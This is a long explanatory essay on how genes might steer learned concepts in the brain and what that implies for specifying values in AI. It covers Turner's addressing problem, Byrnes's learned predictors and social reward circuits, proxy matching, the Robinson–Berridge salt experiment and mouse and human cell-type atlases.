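Turner's essay closes with three possibilities, at least one of which must be true. Perhaps the genome solved the problem. Perhaps it solved the problem in a way that engineers can't copy for AI. Or perhaps, as Turner believes, the genome can't directly reach the vast majority of interesting thoughts and concepts. More than one of these could be true. Genes might reach the concept of another person and miss nearly everything else, and that exception would matter a great deal because so much of what people value involves other people.

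### An address takes up very little space

Making the genome a thousand times longer wouldn't let genes point directly at a learned concept, because learned concepts have no fixed location in the brain. If they did, the genome we have could easily list those locations. At 37 bits for each neuron, a list of a thousand neurons would take less than 5 kilobytes, and the constrained DNA could hold about 16,000 such lists. Genes don't number neurons in this way, but the calculation shows that space isn't the obstacle.

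Space in the genome would matter more if genes described a concept instead of giving its location. One reader of Turner's essay imagined a genome that stored the equivalent of a few pictures of trees. Once the brain matured, some mechanism would run through the pictures and attach a reward to the neurons that responded most strongly. The pictures could be rough, since they would only have to distinguish the tree neurons from the others. The reader meant this as an illustration and didn't expect brains to work that way. Turner agreed that such schemes are possible in theory but thought most of them would fail in practice.

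### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

Turner assumes that the cortex probably starts with random connections, which is roughly Byrnes's hypothesis that it learns from scratch. Byrnes supports this partly with evidence about tiny neurons called granule cells, which combine incoming signals in a huge number of ways. The cerebellum alone has about 50 billion of them, and many areas of cortex have them too. Byrnes thinks each cell receives a random selection of the nearby signals, because a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify all the connections. If so, the neurons further along can use a granule cell's output only by learning what its activity means. Byrnes is unsure whether the wiring is random in vertebrates, but genetically identical fruit flies do have different connections in the equivalent cells.

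In animals raised with their eyelids sewn shut, however, neurons in the visual cortex still respond to edges at particular angles. That looks like innate knowledge, although the cortex may have learned it from waves of spontaneous activity that cross the retina before the eyes open.

Makin and Krakauer (2023) go further in *Against cortical reorganisation*, arguing that genes largely determine the layout of the cortex and that no region can take on a truly new function, even early in life. They reinterpret the ferrets whose auditory cortex received signals from the eyes. Those ferrets did come to rely on the rewired region. When experimenters destroyed it, they largely lost the ability to respond to light on the side it served. But the test only required them to notice a light, and auditory cortex already has much the same basic structure as visual cortex. Makin and Krakauer conclude that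 the region applied a general-purpose computation to a new input.

If they are right, the ferrets are weaker evidence for a universal learning machine than Cannell supposed. This does less damage to Turner's argument, because a region can have a fixed function and still learn its contents. Genes might ensure that one patch of cortex deals with faces without determining which of its neurons will respond to a particular colleague. Turner notes that learning from scratch is a convenient assumption and that his conclusion could hold without it. For example, a cortex born with edge detectors could still store the concept of death in an unpredictable place.

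He does need mature concepts to have no predictable location and code, and brain scans partly support this. *Hyperalignment* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2020) explains that different people's brains represent the same information with different fine-grained patterns of activity, but the relations between the patterns are shared. If two things produce similar patterns in one person's brain, they tend to produce similar patterns in another's. Comparing two people therefore involves calculating a separate transformation for each brain, much as one might rotate two maps until their landmarks line up. The transformation mixes only signals from neighbouring patches of cortex, so the rough location of the information is similar from person to person and only the detail differs.

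These shared relations suggest a way around Turner's argument. If genes fixed where simple sensations register, and concepts always lay at the same distances from one another, the positions of the sensations might determine the positions of everything else. But Haxby and colleagues need recordings from many brains and a lot of computation to line the patterns up. A genome would need a biological mechanism that did the same inside a single head.

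### Marking a region of the brain

Sutskever suggested a simpler solution on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Evolution may have hard-coded something like GPS coordinates in the brain, so that people care about whatever makes the neurons at those coordinates fire. He was especially puzzled by innate social desires, because he thinks they evolved quite recently and so must have been easy to evolve. His suggestion relies on the layout of the cortex. Neurons there connect mostly to their neighbours, so those that work on the same task form a region, and most regions are in about the same place in everyone.

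Sutskever then rejected the idea. Some children have half of their brain removed, and he said that all their brain regions end up in the half that remains. If regions can move, a fixed coordinate would point to the wrong place or to nothing.

Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2021), in *Reorganization of the Social Brain*, studied four adults who had undergone this kind of surgery for epilepsy at ages from 3 months to 20 years. The participants watched a short animated film in a scanner. In healthy people, the film engages one network for thinking about other people's beliefs and feelings and another for thinking about their pain. Both networks looked surprisingly typical in the remaining hemisphere. The four reported some social difficulties, such as having few friends, but none had consistently impaired scores on tests of social and emotional ability.

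This is weaker evidence against Sutskever's idea than he thought. Both networks normally span the two hemispheres roughly symmetrically, so someone who loses the right hemisphere still has most of the regions on the left. Makin and Krakauer make the same point about language. After early damage to the left hemisphere, language relies on the matching areas on the right, which already contribute to it in healthy people. The surgery does count against the idea that genes specify a single coordinate on one side of the brain. But if genes marked matching places on both sides, a patient would still have one of them.

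Turner used people blind from birth to make a similar argument. Suppose that everyone's brain learns to detect edges, then shapes, then people, and that each new concept forms in a predictable position relative to the last. Genes could then build a circuit that checks the usual position of the person concept. Turner pointed out that blindness from birth dramatically changes the brain's layout, so the circuit would check the wrong place in people born blind. If concern for others depended on the circuit, they would have less of it. They don't seem to have less, so he concluded that the circuit either doesn't exist or doesn't matter much.

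However, the brain regions involved in thinking about people hardly seem to move, even in people who grow up blind. In *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases of Theory of Mind* (2009), Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe played stories to blind and sighted adults in a scanner. Stories about what someone believed activated the same set of regions in both groups, including the temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear. Richardson, Saxe and Bedny (2023), in *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children*, compared 17 blind children with 114 sighted ones and found a similar pattern of responses, though weaker in the blind children. The review *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* concludes more broadly that blindness greatly changes the "visual" parts of the brain, which can even take part in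 language, but leaves concepts largely unchanged. A circuit that monitored the temporoparietal junction could therefore work in blind people too.

Such a circuit still wouldn't explain the desire to be well regarded. The temporoparietal junction responds when we think about what is in someone's mind, and it would presumably do so whether a colleague admired us or despised us. A circuit that rewarded activity there would encourage people to think about other minds, whatever those minds contained. To reward only the thought of being admired, it would have to respond to the detailed pattern of activity, which varies from one brain to the next.

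### What blind people's concern for others shows

Turner also considers people blind from birth, who never receive the innate rewards that depend on sight, such as any reward for seeing a smile, yet seem no less likely to care about others. He takes this as a sign that human values can persist despite some changes to the reward function, and so may be less fragile than many AI researchers fear.

He offers this as an impression, and the studies of blind children measure their understanding of other minds instead. In a standard test, the child predicts what a person with a false belief will do. According to Richardson and colleagues, Brambring and Asbrock found in 2010 that sighted children reliably passed such tests at about 5.1 years and blind children at about 6.7. *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested children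 aged 7 to 10 and found that the 23 who were totally blind scored lower than the 60 with normal sight. Blind adults perform much like sighted ones, so the gap appears to close.

A child who is slow to understand others needn't be slow to care about them. The sociopaths in Byrnes's example showed the reverse pattern, understanding others well but caring little about them. But even if blind people care about others as much as sighted people do, they still have voices, touch and warmth to learn from. Their case may show only that the innate social rewards overlap, so that a child can manage without the visual ones. We can't infer much from it about what would happen if all of them were missing.

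### Making a concept form in a chosen place

Turner has changed his mind several times about whether evolution found a way round the problem. At first he put the chance of a circuit that detects thoughts about other people at less than 4 per cent. After talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he put the chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at about 8 per cent. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3 per cent, partly because of a 1950s dispute about animal behaviour. Konrad Lorenz had called the pecking of newly hatched chicks innate, and Daniel Lehrman replied that it could be traced to movements the chick makes inside the egg. Lehrman's argument is a good reason to distrust the label "innate", but it has little bearing on whether genes can locate a concept.

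In October 2024 Turner raised his estimate to 30 per cent because of an AI experiment he had helped run. A neural network learns by making small adjustments to its connections after each example. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) restricted which parts of a network certain examples could adjust. They trained a language model with 303 million adjustable numbers. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the model learn only through one chosen position in the list of values its middle layers pass along. After training, that position was strongly associated with California, and also with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which the researchers hadn't singled out. Increasing the value at that position made the model write about California.

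The researchers chose beforehand where in the network the concept would form, so they didn't have to search for it after training. If genes could do the same in the cortex, they could connect a reward to the chosen location before birth. Turner says it isn't clear that genes can or do work this way, but he thinks it's possible.

However, this method depends on recognising when a concept is present. Cloud and colleagues could look for the word "California", but genes have no label for death or status. They might have one for a face or a cry, if an innate circuit can detect it. The detector wouldn't have to catch every case. In another of the experiments, a simulated agent learned to travel to two kinds of square, and the researchers could separate the two behaviours inside the network with labels for only 1 per cent of the training data. So a crude detector that fired occasionally might be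 enough to draw a much richer concept to a known place.

Even then, genes would reach the concept through something the senses can detect. Turner's argument makes an innate detector for thoughts of death or status unlikely, but indirect routes like this one are still possible, and Cannell, Byrnes and the AI researcher Jan Kulveit have each proposed others. Turner also took the argument as strong evidence that innate circuitry is relatively simple, but the addressing problem limits what each circuit can detect, not how many circuits there are.

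## How could crude innate signals produce values about things evolution never met?

A brainstem circuit can react to a small, dark thing skittering towards the body, but it can't recognize the word "spider". Yet many people shudder when someone tells them there is a spider on their back. The word differs from language to language, so genes can't have prepared anyone for it. The crude reaction has somehow become attached to a learned idea, although genes couldn't specify where in the brain the idea would form. Cannell, Byrnes and Kulveit explain this attachment in different ways.

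### A crude detector that a learned one replaces

Cannell proposed his mechanism, proxy matching, in a reply to Turner. It starts with an innate proxy, a simple, genetically specified detector whose output usually coincides with something that mattered for fitness. In a newly hatched chick, the proxy responds to anything large that moves nearby and stays around, which is nearly always a parent. Meanwhile the chick's brain is learning to tell things apart, and its representation of the mother tends to be active whenever the proxy is. This match singles out that representation and links it to the urge to follow. As the chick sees more of her, the representation becomes more exact and gradually takes over from the proxy. In the end the chick follows only its own parents, or something that closely resembles them.

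The proxy can be simple because it only has to fit the mother better than it fits anything else the chick is learning about at that early stage.

If the attachment forms like this, it should go wrong in particular ways. A person or a glider can also set off the proxy, and a chick that meets one at the right age may follow it instead. Cannell finds similar errors in people. He thinks sexual attraction starts from crude detectors for faces, body shape and symmetry, while another circuit suppresses attraction to whoever was most familiar in childhood. So people can be attracted to pictures, and siblings who grew up apart can be attracted to each other. Anger can attach to inanimate objects, but jealousy seems to do so less often. Cannell thinks this is because jealousy forms in two stages. Attraction first fixes attention on one person, and then detectors for gaze, smiles, laughter and touch,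 which are signs that objects don't give, help to identify when that person is drawn to someone else.

Cannell is explaining facts that were already known, so their fit with his explanation is only modest support for it. The pictures also pose a slight problem for his explanation. An adult knows that a drawing isn't a person, so if a learned circuit had fully replaced the crude detector, it isn't obvious why the drawing should still have an effect. The learned circuit may also respond to appearance alone, or the detector may keep some influence for life.

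Turner liked the reply but doubted that it showed genes reliably locating learned concepts. Cannell answered that the method is reliable only when an animal's early surroundings are normal. Turner told another reader that imprinting depends on things the senses detect directly, which his argument had always allowed. He couldn't think of any proxy for being cheated that would explain why people care so much about punishing cheats. Cannell's two-stage account of jealousy begins to answer this, since it builds an abstract idea out of simpler ones, but he offers no evidence that jealousy develops this way.

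### From a flinch to a spoken word

Byrnes's mechanism keeps the crude detector permanently at work as a teacher. Its pupil is a learned predictor, a circuit that learns to forecast an innate response from learned concepts. Byrnes also calls such circuits thought assessors. He uses the fear of spiders as an example in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), and Marblestone went through much the same case with Patel. Put together, their accounts run as follows:

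1. Something small, dark and high in contrast skitters towards a child. A visual circuit in the brainstem detects it and the child flinches, which is unpleasant and so acts as negative reward.
2. The same circuit turns the child's eyes and attention to the spider, interrupting any daydream.
3. A group of neurons, probably in the amygdala, receives signals from the child's world model. Each flinch acts as a correction. If the neurons failed to forecast it, their connections change so that the concepts active just beforehand will activate them more strongly next time.
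4. Eventually the concept of a spider is enough to activate the predictor, even with no spider in view.
5. The predictor's output can itself trigger the brainstem's reaction.
6. Hearing the word "spider" activates the concept, which activates the predictor, which sets off the unease.

Genes have to supply the detector, the reaction and a predictor with access to a wide range of signals from the world model. They don't have to specify which of those signals represents spiders, because the predictor learns that through training, so Turner's addressing problem doesn't arise. Marblestone applies the same idea to friendship. If the brainstem has a crude innate test for friendliness, the neurons that matter for friendship are whichever ones turn out to predict the test's result.

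In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes explains why ordinary learning from rewards wouldn't be enough without a predictor that can trigger the reaction. Suppose that only the sight of a spider could produce negative reward. Someone who saw a spider and then closed their eyes would feel better, and would soon learn that closing their eyes works as well as leaving the room. A predictor prevents this because believing that a spider is nearby remains unpleasant.

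The shift of attention in step 2 also matters. Without it, a predictor might learn to trigger the alarm at thoughts of Taylor Swift if a spider appeared while someone was daydreaming about her. Byrnes also suggests that the predictor learns only while a person is attending to what is in front of them. It still produces an output during memory and imagination, but its connections don't change. If they did, thinking about spiders without meeting one would gradually erase the fear.

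A reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* objected that the predictor would still learn far too many associations. When a spider appears in a dark corner, the brain also represents the corner, the person standing nearby and the fabric of one's clothes. Byrnes replied that attention moves about ten times a second, so fewer things are active at the crucial moment than one might suppose. He does expect some spillover, and says a person might come to dread the corner of the basement, for example.

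*A role for the superior colliculus in the modulation of threat responsiveness* (2012), a review of primate research, gives evidence for the first step by linking this brainstem area to the detection of snakes and emotional faces. But nobody has traced the whole sequence from a flinch to a spoken word in a human brain. Byrnes describes the detectors and predictors as "rock-solid in my mind" and is somewhat less sure about the control of attention. Marblestone calls the theory "very speculative" and says it is hard to name the exact next experiment.

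### Binding new brains to old bodies

Kulveit thinks Turner posed the problem in the wrong order, as if evolution had first built a learning brain and then had to find goals inside it. Living things pursued goals long before they had a cortex. Organisms without neurons find food, avoid danger and reproduce, and an embryo reliably grows into the right shape. All this requires control systems that detect and correct errors.

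In Kulveit's account, when evolution added a brain that learns by prediction, it connected the new brain to these older control systems. Their states reach the brain through interoception, the sense of the body's internal condition, such as hunger or a racing heart. The brain learns to predict these signals along with everything else, so its concepts of food and danger form partly as ways of predicting what the body will do. Genes then fix certain predictions in place, such as that the body won't be hungry. The brain can make this prediction come true only by finding food, so it learns what it needs to know about food. Kulveit thinks genes can direct the brain toward sex, or love for one's family, relatively easily in the same way.

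Kulveit's account, unlike Byrnes's, doesn't need a special circuit to link concepts to innate reactions, because the whole world model already learns to predict the body. On this account, if the old control systems are elaborate, a short genetic instruction connecting the brain to them could bring in a complicated goal. The instruction would be short only because the genome already describes the goal elsewhere.

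Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this older circuitry. But when Kulveit later said evolution had used the mechanism, Turner asked, "Do we... know this?" He expected some of it to happen, but knew of no evidence that it gives genes meaningful access to abstract concepts. He also didn't see how complicated body signals would make love for family any easier to specify.

Kulveit argues that anyone can feel the effect by thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon. The thought does produce a bodily reaction, but Byrnes's learned predictors would produce it too. The example shows that learned ideas can set off old reactions, but not how the connection formed or whether similar connections exist for ideas with no obvious bodily reaction to predict.

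### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

An experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) provides firmer evidence that innate signals can change the value of a learned cue. A metal lever slid into a cage of rats, and then an intensely salty solution flowed directly into their mouths. The rats found the solution disgusting and learned to avoid the lever. They approached a different lever that signalled sugar.

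The researchers then used injections to make the rats severely short of sodium, a state they had never been in before. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats immediately jumped on it and gnawed it, even though every experience they'd had of it was bad. They hadn't yet tasted salt in their new state, so they couldn't have learned that it had become pleasant.

This rules out a simple account in which a cue carries a single stored value, the average of whatever has followed it. Under that account, the rats would have kept avoiding the lever until they had tasted the salt again. Their brains must instead have stored something about what the lever predicted and combined it with the body's present need. The rats had never learned that salt is good when sodium is low, so that part was presumably innate. They had to learn what the lever predicted, because evolution had not prepared them for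 metal levers.

Byrnes's theory fits this well. One of the forecasts Marblestone lists is "Am I about to taste salt?" A predictor could have learned to forecast salt when the lever appeared, even while the rats hated salt. An innate circuit would then only have to treat that forecast as bad when the body has plenty of sodium and good when it has too little.

Other explanations fit too. In an online discussion with Byrnes about the experiment, one reader proposed that the brain has a built-in category for food. Each food would have a learned profile of tastes and nutrients, and innate circuits would compare that profile with whatever the body lacks. Byrnes agreed with much of this but objected that a world model learned from scratch has no built-in category for food. Kulveit could say that the brain had already linked its knowledge of salt to a body signal, the sodium shortage. The rats' behaviour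 looks more like automatic attraction than a plan, because they gnawed the lever even though gnawing it had never produced salt. They might instead have reasoned that the lever meant salt and that they needed salt, but even then they would have needed an innate reason to want it.

In the same discussion, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against treating this as a very simple goal. People share much of the rat's machinery and can imagine craving salt, which makes the goal seem easier to describe than it is.

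The experiment shows an innate signal spreading to a cue that predicts it, but genes can easily build a detector for salt because it has its own taste receptors. For the same process to explain the shame of making a mistake in front of an admired scientist, there would have to be some innate signal that makes social situations matter, as the taste of salt made the lever matter.

### Sympathy and approval

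Byrnes argues that social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, never to what they see or think. The brainstem has no representation of a saxophone, so it couldn't use the information that someone is looking at one. But it already produces pain, pleasure and stress, so genes could build rules about these.

The process starts with innate cues that another person is present. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) lists faces, the way people walk, speech sounds and soft touch. Any of these turns on a signal in the steering subsystem that marks the current thought as about a person. A learned predictor extends the signal to people who aren't in the room.

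Next, the brain has to find out what the other person feels. Suppose Ben sees his friend Zoe looking stressed. Ben already has predictors that forecast his own stress from his bodily feelings. Byrnes proposes that the signal for a person turns Ben's attention away from his own body for a fraction of a second. The predictors then use Ben's idea of how Zoe feels, instead of his own feelings, and forecast stress. Because the signal for a person is on, the steering subsystem treats the stress as Zoe's. Ben doesn't need to take her perspective in any deep sense, as long as her face brings the idea of stress to mind.

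Whether Zoe's feelings are good or bad news for Ben depends on an innate setting that runs from friend to enemy. The strength of his reaction depends on how much she arouses him physically, which Byrnes treats as a measure of how much is at stake. Byrnes splits the resulting rewards into four kinds:

| | Zoe is thinking about something else | Zoe is thinking about Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ben sees Zoe as a friend | Sympathy reward: Ben wants her to be happy | Approval reward: Ben wants her to like and admire him |
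| Ben sees Zoe as an enemy | Schadenfreude reward: Ben wants her to suffer | Provocation reward: Ben wants to pick a fight |

A single circuit could produce all four, even though it can't detect whether Zoe is thinking about Ben. Eye contact is an especially strong cue that a person is present, and people who make eye contact are usually thinking about each other. The same is true when someone turns to face Ben or says "hey". So the circuit often fires when Zoe's pleasure is about Ben, and he comes to want her to feel good about him in particular.

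This could explain how the idea leads to shame in Marblestone's example of the scientist. Marblestone knows that the scientist's opinion matters, so the thought of him is arousing. Imagining his reaction brings displeasure to mind, and the circuit turns the displeasure of someone important and well liked into negative reward. Genes had to supply detectors for faces and voices and a rule about feelings, while everything about the scientist, his field and the nature of the mistake was learned.

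Byrnes argues that sympathy reward makes people help their friends, but also tempts them to look away from suffering, decide that the victim is an enemy or stop thinking of the victim as a person. He thinks approval reward explains pride, credit-seeking, blame avoidance and much of people's obedience to norms. In *Social drives 2* (2025), he notes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, because a person's approval counts only if that person seems important. He guesses that people imagine how they look to others perhaps 10,000 times a day, getting a small dose of approval each time.

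The theory could also explain the sociopaths in Byrnes's earlier example. If their physical arousal is unusually low, both sympathy and approval are weak, while hunger and curiosity, which don't depend on arousal in this way, can remain normal. Byrnes also predicts that people with fairly low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, tend to care more about status relative to compassion, because only strong cues such as eye contact affect them. He hasn't checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction.

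According to Byrnes's earlier essay *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, rodent studies clearly establish that groups of neurons in the steering subsystem can orchestrate innate social reactions. Rats will also free a trapped rat, but only if they are friendly with it. Byrnes accepts that his circuit isn't needed to explain this, because rats might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. The brief loss of attention to one's own body, the reading of other people's feelings and the friend-to-enemy setting are all conjecture. He considers his specific social circuits "oversimplified at best".

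### Could status itself be an innate goal?

In the exchange with Cannell described earlier, Byrnes argued for an innate drive for status. He still thinks innate drives make people seek status, but no longer thinks any of them is specifically for status or even for being admired. Evolutionary psychologists sometimes propose innate drives to lead, dominate or imitate successful people. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes says such drives are "at the wrong level" to be plausible as neuroscience. Leadership and success are learned concepts, so an innate circuit would need a simpler signal.

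He compares this with the fear of heights. People avoid falling off cliffs partly because they understand the danger and partly because looking down makes them anxious. This anxiety is an innate response to the view over the edge, not to the idea of a fatal accident. Similarly, he thinks that people seek prestige because being admired feels good, and that a separate innate drive makes being feared rewarding. Both drives lead to high status, though neither circuit represents status.

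*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues against this view. The essay points out that the signs of status vary enormously between cultures, yet people recognise them and plan whole careers around them. People even compete for prestige on internet forums where they never see one another's faces. The visible features that attract men can be listed, and learning that a woman is infertile doesn't make her less attractive to them, but there is no such list for status. The essay concludes that evolution can sometimes make an abstract concept into a long-term goal.

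Byrnes replied that approval reward has to begin with people meeting in person, but that learned predictors then extend it to similar situations, including online ones. This explains the forums without an innate concept of status. It also explains why the trick wouldn't work for every concept. The brain can get from Ben's happiness to Zoe's because both involve the idea of happiness, but nothing in Ben's own feelings connects in a comparable way to the idea of having many descendants.

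Another reader suspected that the essay had defined the innate goal to fit the outcome, since people may call something "status" because they ended up wanting it. After learning that grooming is a mark of status in some primates, the reader didn't look for chances to be groomed. If people had an innate goal of status in general, one might expect the fact to prompt at least a little interest.

Surveys of human behaviour can't easily settle whether people want status itself or the feeling of approval. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) reviews a wide range of studies and concludes that it is. People's well-being, self-esteem and health appear to depend on how much status they have. But the review defines status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, and a person driven by approval reward would want respect and admiration anyway.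 Cases where admiration and real standing diverge would be more informative. Byrnes mentions that people might become addicted to flattering digital friends. If many did so while their standing among other people declined, that would suggest they had wanted the feeling of approval more than status itself.

Norms raise a similar dispute. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have acted as reward and punishment since early in human history, and so helped pass norms on. That argument fits approval reward but doesn't depend on Byrnes's circuit. By contrast, Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes the view that people have psychological machinery dedicated to norms, which helps them learn local rules, follow them and punish people who break them.

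Punishment is harder for Byrnes to explain. A reader of *Social drives 2* accepted that people might punish dishonesty to win the approval of those who value honesty. But the reader objected that this works only if onlookers already see punishment as a sign that someone values honesty, which they could learn only by seeing people punish, so approval reward could keep the practice going but not start it. Byrnes replied that it could start with ordinary conflicts. If Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth keeps pressing for sushi, Alice may begin to treat Beth as an enemy and get angry. Everyone learns from such quarrels that people get angry about things they dislike, and can then use anger to show where they stand. The reply is plausible, but Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out how a quarrel would change the friend-to-enemy setting.

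The theory relies heavily on that setting. A reader of *Social drives 1* pointed out that a close friend's success can feel more threatening than a stranger's, and that people can feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier. Byrnes thinks the setting can flip rapidly as a person attends to different things about someone, which could explain both cases. But a setting that can flip at any moment will fit almost any behaviour unless someone can measure it independently. Byrnes guesses that it consists of two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that inhibit each other, which as far as he knows are "not yet known to science". He does suggest that researchers could look for the signal that marks a thought as being about a person by finding one of the brainstem's innate detectors, such as the one for faces, and testing each place its connections lead.

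## Do cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem show how complex innate drives are?

Since 2023, several teams have catalogued the cell types in the mouse brain and, less thoroughly, the human brain. If Byrnes's two rival groups of neurons exist, these catalogues may already include them without anyone knowing what they do. The hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes places most innate drives, contain many more types of neuron than the far larger cortex. Some neuroscientists think this shows that the innate reward function is complicated. If they are right, counting cell types might improve on guesses such as Byrnes's few thousand lines of pseudocode.

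### Sorting neurons by their genes

Early anatomists classified neurons by shape. Koch, in *A Cell Atlas Reveals the Biodiversity inside Our Head*, describes Santiago Ramón y Cajal's drawings of them, including Purkinje cells, which branch like coral. Single-cell RNA sequencing instead classifies neurons by which genes they use. Nearly every cell has the same DNA, but different cells use different genes, and each makes RNA copies of the genes it is using. Researchers separate brain tissue into single cells or nuclei, attach a different chemical barcode to the RNA from each one, and read all the RNA together. They use the barcodes to work out how much RNA each cell had made from each gene. A program then groups cells with similar readings into clusters, each a candidate cell type. Because this process destroys the tissue, researchers also measure RNA in thin slices of brain to find out where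 each cluster is.

Patel asked Marblestone, "Why would each reward function need a different cell type?" Marblestone's answer was about wiring. In a network that learns, genes can give many similar neurons rough connections and leave experience to adjust them. But a child who flinches at the first insect that skitters towards them has had no such experience, so the neurons that detect the insect must already connect to the neurons that produce the flinch.

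Genes can make one neuron carry a particular protein on its surface and make another form a synapse wherever it meets that protein. They can't number neurons individually, so they can't distinguish between two neighbouring neurons with identical proteins. If one belongs in the flinch circuit and the other in a circuit for tasting salt, they need different surface proteins, which makes them different cell types.

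Patrick Mineault, a computational neuroscientist, used to think of cell types as a "mere 'implementation detail'". In a 2026 essay quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Cell types*, he says he changed his mind, partly through conversations with Marblestone, Byrnes and Zador. He starts with the point that steak isn't rewarding in itself, which he takes from Andrew Barto, who helped develop reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards). Circuits in the eater's brain assign value to the steak's fat, salt, heat and texture, and for primary rewards genes must specify those circuits. If genes use cell types to build them, we should be able to learn something about the rewards from a catalogue of types.

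A cluster, however, is only a rough substitute for the labels that a developing circuit uses. Marblestone allowed that another kind of wiring rule might work, and the model by Barabási and colleagues uses one in which a neuron's position helps determine its connections. The catalogues also describe adult animals, and some of the genes that guided the wiring may have switched off by adulthood.

### What the atlases contain

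For *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (2023), Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues sampled about 7 million cells, roughly 5 per cent of those in a mouse brain, and kept the 4 million with the best data. They sorted these into 34 classes, which they divided into 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and finally 5,322 clusters. Neurons account for 98 per cent of the clusters. The table shows the number of subclasses and clusters in each of six broad groups of neurons.

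| Group of neurons in the mouse | Subclasses | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex and hippocampus, excitatory | 38 | 517 |
| Cortex, striatum and pallidum, inhibitory | 52 | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and part of the amygdala | 73 | 1,404 |
| Thalamus and habenula, excitatory | 10 | 148 |
| Midbrain and hindbrain, excitatory, serotonin and dopamine | 84 | 1,431 |
| Midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, inhibitory | 75 | 1,040 |

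The rows add up to more than the atlas's 5,205 neuronal clusters because Yao and colleagues let the striatum and hypothalamus groups overlap, and these share at least 386 clusters. The three rows centred on the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain contain about 3,900 clusters, three-quarters of the neuronal total.

A second team reached a similar result with its own data and methods. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) analysed 4.4 million nuclei from 55 mice and found 4,998 clusters, which they estimate is about 90 per cent of what further sampling would reveal. The midbrain had the greatest variety, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla in the hindbrain. Of the clusters the team could place on a map of the brain, 60 per cent were confined to three or fewer small structures.

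Human data are sparser. Siletti and colleagues (2023) sampled more than 100 places in three adult brains and analysed over 3.3 million cells, according to the conference report *RNA regulation in brain function and disease 2022 (NeuroRNA)*. They sorted the cells into 31 broad superclusters, 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, and again found high diversity in the midbrain and hindbrain. Earlier human studies had covered only parts of the cortex and found a little over 100 types, BBC Science Focus reports. Ed Lein, who led several related studies, told The New York Times (2023) that the human atlas was a first draft. A human brain has about 170 billion cells. Siletti and colleagues examined around one in 50,000, compared with one in 20 for the mouse, so they could easily have missed rare types.

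In 2025, Tadross and colleagues sorted about 433,000 cells from the human hypothalamus into 452 types and found that most types of neuron resembled types in mice, with some notable exceptions. This makes the mouse a reasonable guide to the human hypothalamus, although similar cells could still be connected differently.

### Copies and specialists

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) explains the imbalance with Byrnes's two subsystems. Chen and Macosko both worked on the atlas by Langlieb and colleagues. They credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea, so they are applying his theory to new data rather than arriving at it independently.

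They argue that evolution has mostly added more copies of the same parts to the learning subsystem. The cortex repeats a small arrangement of cells, and what each patch does depends mainly on the signals it receives, so areas for vision and language can share most of their cell types. This could also explain how the human cortex grew to twice the size of a chimpanzee's in only 6 million years. The cells that produce cortical neurons multiplied more, and few new cell types had to evolve.

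The steering subsystem, in which Chen and Macosko include the pallidum, does many unrelated jobs. They think it runs hundreds of routines, each with specialised cells. To swallow, for example, an animal has to contract dozens of head muscles in the right order while tracking its breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. A few of the subsystem's cell types are abundant, but most are extremely rare. An animal gains little from a million copies of a swallowing circuit, whereas extra copies of circuits in the cortex let it learn more.

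Chen and Macosko extend the argument to rewards. The chess program AlphaZero develops all its strategy from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An animal has to avoid thirst, suffocation, poison and injury, often without a second chance, so they expect its reward function to contain many separate signals. They call it "high-dimensional", and their list of innate drives includes loneliness, embarrassment, compassion and curiosity.

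Chen and Macosko describe the difference between the subsystems with two scaling laws of the form T = kNᵇ, where T is the number of cell types, N is the number of neurons, and k and b are constants. They say that b is below 1 in the learning subsystem, so ten times as many neurons come with fewer than ten times as many types, and above 1 in the steering subsystem, where the increase in types is more than tenfold. They base the contrast between regions on counts of neurons and types in the mouse brain, but they give no value for either exponent and describe no statistical fit, so the laws are only a sketch.

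If the second law also applied between species, the human hypothalamus and brainstem should have tens of thousands of cell types, because they surely contain more than ten times as many neurons as a mouse's. Siletti and colleagues found about 3,300 types in the entire human brain. Sparse sampling may explain some of the shortfall, but the close match between human and mouse types in the hypothalamus suggests that bigger steering areas also consist partly of extra copies of the same types.

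Yao and colleagues also disagree with Chen and Macosko about how distinct the cell types are. Chen and Macosko describe the types in the hypothalamus and brainstem as "highly discrete". Yao and colleagues report that the lower part of the brain has more types but that they are closely related, while the upper part has fewer types that differ more sharply. Thousands of closely related types would take fewer genetic instructions than thousands of unrelated ones, so the number of types implies less complexity if Yao and colleagues are right.

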